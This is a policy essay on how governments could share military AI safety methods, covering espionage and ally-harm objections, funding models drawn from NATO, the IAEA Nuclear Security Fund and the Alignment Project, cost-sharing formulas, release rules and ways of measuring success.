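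Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which might give them a chance to share AI safety methods. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI, but the dialogue could cover false alarms from early-warning software, which all three countries would gain from reducing. The dialogue may not get that far. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic at this stage because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

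### Objections to sharing with a rival

The oldest objection to sharing safety methods is that it creates opportunities for espionage. Engineers who meet to compare test methods also learn who the other side's experts are, what worries them and what they avoid discussing. Shared software can contain hidden code. Accusations of spying ended the exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in 1999, and suspicion alone could end an exchange on AI safety.

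The risk depends on how closely the two sides work together. A government can publish an incident form without inviting visitors or receiving software. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between pursuing the same goal separately and working on it together, and most of the methods at the top of the table require only separate work. Spies would have the most to gain from joint testing, and the objection to it seems right to me for weapons.

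Critics also object that the United States would give more than it received if American testing is better than Chinese or Russian testing, as the US commission on AI believed in 2021. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sharing a safety method that also makes AI much more capable would shrink that lead.

Some people in China suspect the opposite, that safety talks could become a polite way to slow China down. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Either suspicion could stop an agreement, though they cannot both be entirely right.

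Supporters of sharing can answer that both sides can gain even if one gives more than the other. If a rule shared by the United States makes a Chinese drone turn back from a Japanese island, the United States has avoided a crisis with China over an ally, even if it received nothing in return. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that talks have been easier because Trump believes the United States is ahead. A later president could be more reluctant if the gap closed. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

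A rival may also use common standards to its own advantage. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies promoted telecommunications standards through a UN agency, which then helped China justify imposing them on foreign firms. They regard this as an exception, and most standards bodies still work well. A military format is also less vulnerable to this, because nobody has to buy equipment that complies with it. The greater danger is that a government would define "incident" so narrowly that its own accidents never counted.

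Talks attached to trade negotiations can also be used as leverage. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met three days later and discussed AI, which suggests the talks can survive an ordinary dispute over technology. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test, and an incident channel would matter most during such a crisis.

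The hardest objection to answer is that sharing could harm allies. If the United States helped Russia improve its target recognisers while Russia was fighting Ukraine, Russian drones might hit fewer buses and more Ukrainian soldiers. American officials might accept that trade because their own troops were not in danger, but Ukrainians would be harmed without having been consulted. Any weighing of harms and benefits has to include the countries that the rival is most likely to attack, and their governments should have a say before the rival receives anything that would greatly increase its capabilities.

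They might well agree to some of the other methods. A rule that turned Russian drones away from the Polish border when they lost contact would protect Poland and do little to help Russia fight in Ukraine, although Russia could reuse the drones that returned.

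## How would a joint programme be set up, paid for and judged?

A government can publish an incident-report format or a lost-link rule on its own. Governments need a joint programme to develop a method that none of them would pay for alone, or to test one on each other's equipment. No such programme seems to exist for military AI, but three funds in neighbouring fields have had to settle similar questions about membership, funding and results.

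NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme pays for civil research with uses in defence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, runs a Nuclear Security Fund that helps countries protect nuclear material against theft and sabotage. The British-led Alignment Project funds research on controlling AI.

### Who belongs

NATO's *Multi-Year Project (MYP) Handbook* (2025) requires every research project to include an institution from a NATO member and one from a partner country, such as Ukraine, Japan or Pakistan. Everyone who works on the project must be a national of a member or partner country. NATO has suspended its partnerships with Russia, Belarus and Afghanistan.

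The IAEA is much more open. Its statute, reproduced in IAEA (2026), bars it from attaching political or military conditions to its help if they conflict with the statute. According to the IAEA, China, Pakistan and the United States all paid into the Nuclear Security Fund in 2024. The IAEA also spent Russian money that year, while Russian troops were at a Ukrainian nuclear power station where the agency had staff.

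Rivals can therefore pay into the same fund, even during a war. But this is easier for nuclear security, because every government wants to keep plutonium away from thieves, and the agency leaves each state responsible for its own security. Governments don't share an interest in better target recognisers. For military AI, it seems more realistic for a group of allies to pay for the programme and make the decisions, and for other states to use what the group publishes. Rivals could cooperate on a few subjects, such as incident reports.

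The members also need a way to choose projects. At NATO, governments nominate scientists to judge the proposals but do not instruct them. The allies then approve or reject the proposals the scientists recommend. A military programme could copy this. Governments will insist on a veto, but the scientists can stop a weak project that would otherwise be chosen just because it was its country's turn.

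### Who pays

A country benefits when its neighbours' drones stop straying, whether or not it helped pay for the improvement. Each government therefore has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. The IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* counts 48 member states that have ever contributed to the fund, out of about 180 in the agency. The rest are not all free-riders, because many are poor countries that the fund is meant to help.

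A formula for sharing costs can make joining worthwhile for more countries. In this invented example, a programme costs $100 million a year, and each country's "gain" is the value it gets from safer systems and cheaper testing. The last three columns show what each country would pay.

| Country | Gain ($m) | Equal shares | By national income | By gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, large, with forces near a rival | 60 | 20 | 45 | 43 |
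| B, medium-sized | 40 | 20 | 20 | 29 |
| C, medium-sized | 20 | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| D, rich and far from any rival | 10 | 20 | 15 | 7 |
| E, small and on a rival's border | 10 | 20 | 5 | 7 |

The programme is worth $140 million to the five countries together, but no country gains enough to pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, D and E would each lose $10 million and stay out. Splitting it by national income would work for every country except D. If each country paid in proportion to its gain, all five would be better off, but nobody can check how much a country gains. If D claimed that the programme was worth only $5 million to it, its bill would fall from about $7 million to less than $4 million.

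NATO bases members' shares of its common funding on national income, which governments can look up. NATO (2026) has set the ceiling for that funding at €6.5 billion for 2027. Members still bargain over their shares, and since 2021 the United States and Germany have paid equal amounts, although the American economy is several times larger.

Even with a formula, D could stay out and still benefit. To discourage this, the countries could agree to start only when pledges reach $95 million. If D then refused to pay its $7 million, the others would have only $93 million, and D would lose a programme worth $10 million to it. But D knows that A would still gain if it paid D's share as well, so D might refuse anyway.

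The programme would probably work better if it kept some benefits for countries that pay, such as votes on which projects to fund, places on courses and discounted days at a test range. Members should not withhold safety methods from a country for not paying, because that country's next accident might involve a member's aircraft. They could also let small countries pay in kind, by counting a month of an engineer's time or a week at a winter test range at a fixed price.

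Another problem with voluntary funds is that donors like to choose how their money is spent. Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a payment to the Nuclear Security Fund for purposes that include raising awareness of cyber threats to nuclear facilities. In 2024 only 9% of contributions came without such conditions. At the end of that year the fund had €67 million in reserve, but the agency could not pay for a list of activities because donors' conditions ruled them out. In March 2026 the EU (2026), which has given nearly €67 million since 2003, told the agency's board that parts of the work were still significantly underfunded.

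The reserve evens out spending when funding varies. The fund's yearly allotment fell from €94 million in 2020 to €23 million in 2021 and €20 million in 2022, then rose to €48 million in 2023. The fund's spending grew much more steadily, from about €15 million in 2020 to €33 million in 2024, because the agency could carry money over. A programme that employs testers would need a similar reserve, since it can't dismiss three-quarters of them after a bad year and rehire them after a good one.

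The Alignment Project shows how uncertain a voluntary fund can be. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a web page updated after the first grants were awarded, says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. NATO plans its common funding five years ahead, which would suit test ranges and long trials better.

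### What the grants pay for

NATO's research grants are typically worth €250,000 to €400,000 over two or three years. NATO pays no overheads and at most a quarter of a researcher's salary. If a full-time tester costs €80,000 a year, NATO would pay at most €20,000, and the tester's institute would have to pay at least €60,000. This arrangement suits a university with permanent staff, but a country that has no testers may have no institute to pay the rest. A programme meant to help such countries should therefore be ready to pay whole salaries.

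The Alignment Project gave out more than £27 million in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000, and can also provide computing time. About a fifth of the money came from OpenAI, whose models are among those the research is meant to make safer. NATO does not give grants to companies, though they may take part as future users of the results. A military programme needs AI companies' cooperation because they own many of the models. The programme could accept their money and still keep them out of decisions about research on their own products.

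Some of the grants could be small and quick. Kraprayoon points to an earlier American scheme of this kind, in which more than 10% of projects were linked to "transformative" results. That is a good return if each grant is small. Quick grants would also let the programme respond when someone finds a new way to fool a classifier.

NATO pays in instalments and can withhold the next one if a project is going badly. A joint programme could likewise withhold the last fifth of each grant until a laboratory in another country has repeated the work to check the results.

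NATO claims no rights over its grantees' inventions and leaves the grantees to agree on who owns them. Ten governments could therefore pay for a safety test program whose owner then refuses to let three of them use it. Kraprayoon proposes that companies in an American research consortium keep the commercial rights, and that the government be allowed to use the results for any government purpose. A joint programme would need to give every member government that right to use the results.

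### Who may receive the results

The members would also need a release review, in which engineers, lawyers and intelligence officers decide who may receive each part of a method. The rules below are invented, but they follow from the earlier sorting of methods by what each one reveals and how much it helps a weapon.

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Paying allies | Test programs, shared images, range time, visiting engineers | After a 30-day check |
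| All states | Written methods, report formats, general software | Within six months, unless a reviewer objects in writing |
| Rivals | Everything published, and workshops on subjects such as lost-link rules | Once members agree on the subject and have consulted the countries most at risk |

Publication is the default because reviewers have a reason to be too cautious. A reviewer will get the blame for releasing something dangerous, but not for an accident that a withheld method would have prevented. Requiring a written objection that lapses after a year would make refusing take some effort.

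The members can end a country's access later, as NATO did with its Russian partnership, but they can't take back files they have already shared. They should therefore share with each group only what they could tolerate a government keeping if it later became hostile.

### How methods reach engineers

The table compares ways of spreading a method. The prices of workshops and courses come from NATO's *SPS grant mechanisms*, and the other amounts are rough guesses.

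| Channel | Cost | What it carries best |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Editing and translation, then almost nothing per reader | Concepts, procedures, blank forms |
| Shared software | $1 million a year for five maintainers | Tests that anyone can run |
| Workshop of 2–5 days | €30,000–40,000 for 20–50 people | Early ideas and personal contacts |
| Course of 5–7 days | €60,000 for 20–50 people | Practice with a particular tool |
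| Common test centre | Tens of millions to build, then staff | Trials under the same conditions |
| Secondment for a year | $250,000 per person | Tacit knowledge |
| Joint trial | $20,000 per day at a range, plus travel | Faults that appear in unfamiliar conditions |

Publication is the cheapest way to reach a rival's engineers, and translation helps. The IAEA has 46 nuclear security guides online, and in 2024 it issued translations of some into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

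A place on a NATO course costs between €1,200 and €3,000, not counting salaries. One secondment costs about as much as a hundred such places, and for a simple tool the courses are better value. But a week-long course teaches little tacit knowledge, such as how to recognise a suspicious test result.

A common test centre lets everyone use the same equipment. The IAEA has one at Seibersdorf in Austria, where it held more than half of its international nuclear security training events in 2025. Stanley-Lockman thinks that joint test sites might be the best technical choice for military AI, but that governments would struggle to coordinate them and commit the money. She suggests that governments could start sooner by using existing agreements that let allies pay for time at each other's ranges. Another drawback of a single centre is that all members would test in the same weather and miss the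 same problems.

Joint trials can be run without weapons. NATO's *Annual Report 2025* describes SAPIENCE, a series of competitions in which university teams from four countries send cooperating autonomous drones into simulated disasters. The 2024 round took place inside a mock collapsed building in London. In 2025 the teams went to Alabama, where their drones assessed storm damage, searched for survivors and delivered medical supplies. Moving the same teams to a new setting each year shows how their software performs under distribution shift.

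The IAEA helps countries in two other ways that military testers could copy. Its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) says the agency lent 428 pieces of detection equipment in a year, from a stock of about 1,590. A small army could similarly borrow jammers and decoys for a few weeks of trials. The agency also sends teams of foreign experts to review how a country protects its nuclear sites, if the country asks. It had completed 108 of these missions by the end of 2024, including one that year to the United States. A similar team could review how an ally tests its drones without seeing the results.

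### An invented budget of $100 million

Every figure in this example is invented. The programme spends $100 million a year, nearly three times what the Nuclear Security Fund spent in 2024, and serves ten allied countries. The table gives one budget for countries that have testers and another for those that don't.

| Item | Research-heavy budget | Training-heavy budget |
|---|---|---|
| Research, at $1 million per project each year | $45m: 45 projects | $27m: 27 projects |
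| Test facilities, at $20,000 a day | $30m: 1,500 days | $18m: 900 days |
| Training | $15m: 40 secondments, 50 courses | $45m: 120 secondments, 150 courses |
| Release review | $10m: 40 reviewers | $10m: 40 reviewers |

Each project lasts three years, and one in three produces a usable method. The research-heavy budget therefore yields five methods a year and the training-heavy budget three. At ten flights a day, either budget pays for enough range time to test each new method on about 3,000 flights.

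Suppose bringing one method into use in one country takes four experienced testers a year. Bringing all five methods into use in all ten countries would mean 50 introductions and require 200 testers. The secondments would supply some of them, and the countries would have to supply the rest.

| Introductions per year | Countries have 160 testers between them | Countries have none |
|---|---|---|
| Research-heavy budget | 50 | 10 |
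| Training-heavy budget | 30 | 30 |

If the countries have no testers, most of the methods developed under the research-heavy budget go unused. The training-heavy budget produces fewer methods, but three times as many come into use. If the countries already have 160 testers, the extra training is wasted and the research is worth more.

The division of money should change as local engineers learn. If each visiting tester trains one local engineer who stays in the job, the ten countries will have 120 local testers after a year, and the members can start moving money back to research. The members may struggle to hire 120 experienced testers to send, since even the Pentagon's independent test office has fewer than half that many civilian posts. The programme would probably have to start with fewer secondments and build up.

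Spending ten million dollars on deciding who can read what would help avoid long delays. If each of 50 introductions waited three months for approval, the countries would lose a combined 12.5 years of use. The reviewers would also prepare export licence applications and write versions of each method that members can publish. Suppose they clear all five methods for the allies and three for publication, and propose a workshop with rivals on one. Publication and the workshop would add little to the cost, since other states would have to supply their own testers.

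### Measures that can fail

The members should decide before the programme starts which results would count as failure. Otherwise they will be tempted to count whatever went up.

Spending is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show whether the money was spent well. In 2024 the Nuclear Security Fund spent 116% of its allotment, which the IAEA cites, along with the fund's activities, as evidence of "a high level of efficiency". The number of grant proposals mainly shows that researchers want funding, but NATO treats the record 506 proposals its science programme received in 2025 as a sign of the programme's growing value.

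The number of signatures is a poor measure of a joint programme's success, because a government can sign without having to do anything more, as the declarations on military AI have shown. Download counts are no better, because 28 computers that each fetch a fresh copy of a program every night will produce more than 10,000 downloads a year. Some people who download a test program may also be looking for ways to beat it.

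Adoption in procurement rules is harder to fake. The members could count how many countries require a method in their contracts, then check a sample of contracts to see whether the suppliers delivered the evidence. If fewer than three of the ten countries required the method after three years, the programme would stop paying for it. Stanley-Lockman reports a similar count for an American scheme that tests allies' equipment, in which 280 projects led to purchases over 40 years, or seven a year. That count would be more useful alongside the number of projects that did not lead to purchases.

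Training needs a similar check. The IAEA tests people before and after some of its courses, and surveys them six months later on how they have used what they learned. A joint programme could also send each former trainee a classifier with a hidden fault to see whether they find it.

Planted faults can also help to measure what share of a system's defects testers find before it enters service. The number of defects found is ambiguous on its own, since a rise may mean better testing or worse drones. Suppose engineers plant 20 faults in a system, and testers who don't know about them find 18, along with 45 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, the testers have found about 90% of both, so there were about 50 real faults and about five remain. A programme that works should raise that percentage. The members should also compare the estimate of remaining faults with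 the number that appear after fielding, in case the planted faults were too easy to find.

A sound test should give similar results in two countries. Suppose both run 3,000 trials on the same system, and one finds 12 failures while the other finds 18. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. If the second country finds 30, the two teams are probably doing something differently, because chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Results can also match because both teams use the same faulty test software, so at least one team should write its own.

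The programme is supposed to reduce accidents, and its members need to count them both per use and in total, because a country may fly its drones more once each flight is safer. The rate alone would hide any extra accidents caused by the added flights, and those accidents could make the method look like a failure if members reported only the total.

Serious accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether the programme is working. A country that averages five a year will have two or fewer in about one year in eight by chance. Over four years, the same country would average 20, and it would have ten or fewer in only about one four-year period in 90. The members would therefore have to pool several countries' records, wait for years, or count near misses as well. Near misses are more common, but encouraging people to report them will raise the number reported at first, even if the drones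 are getting safer.

Even a real fall might have another cause, such as a quieter border or better weather. There are too few testers to introduce every method everywhere at once, so some countries will have to wait anyway. If members drew lots for the order, they could compare countries that already had a method with those still waiting for it.
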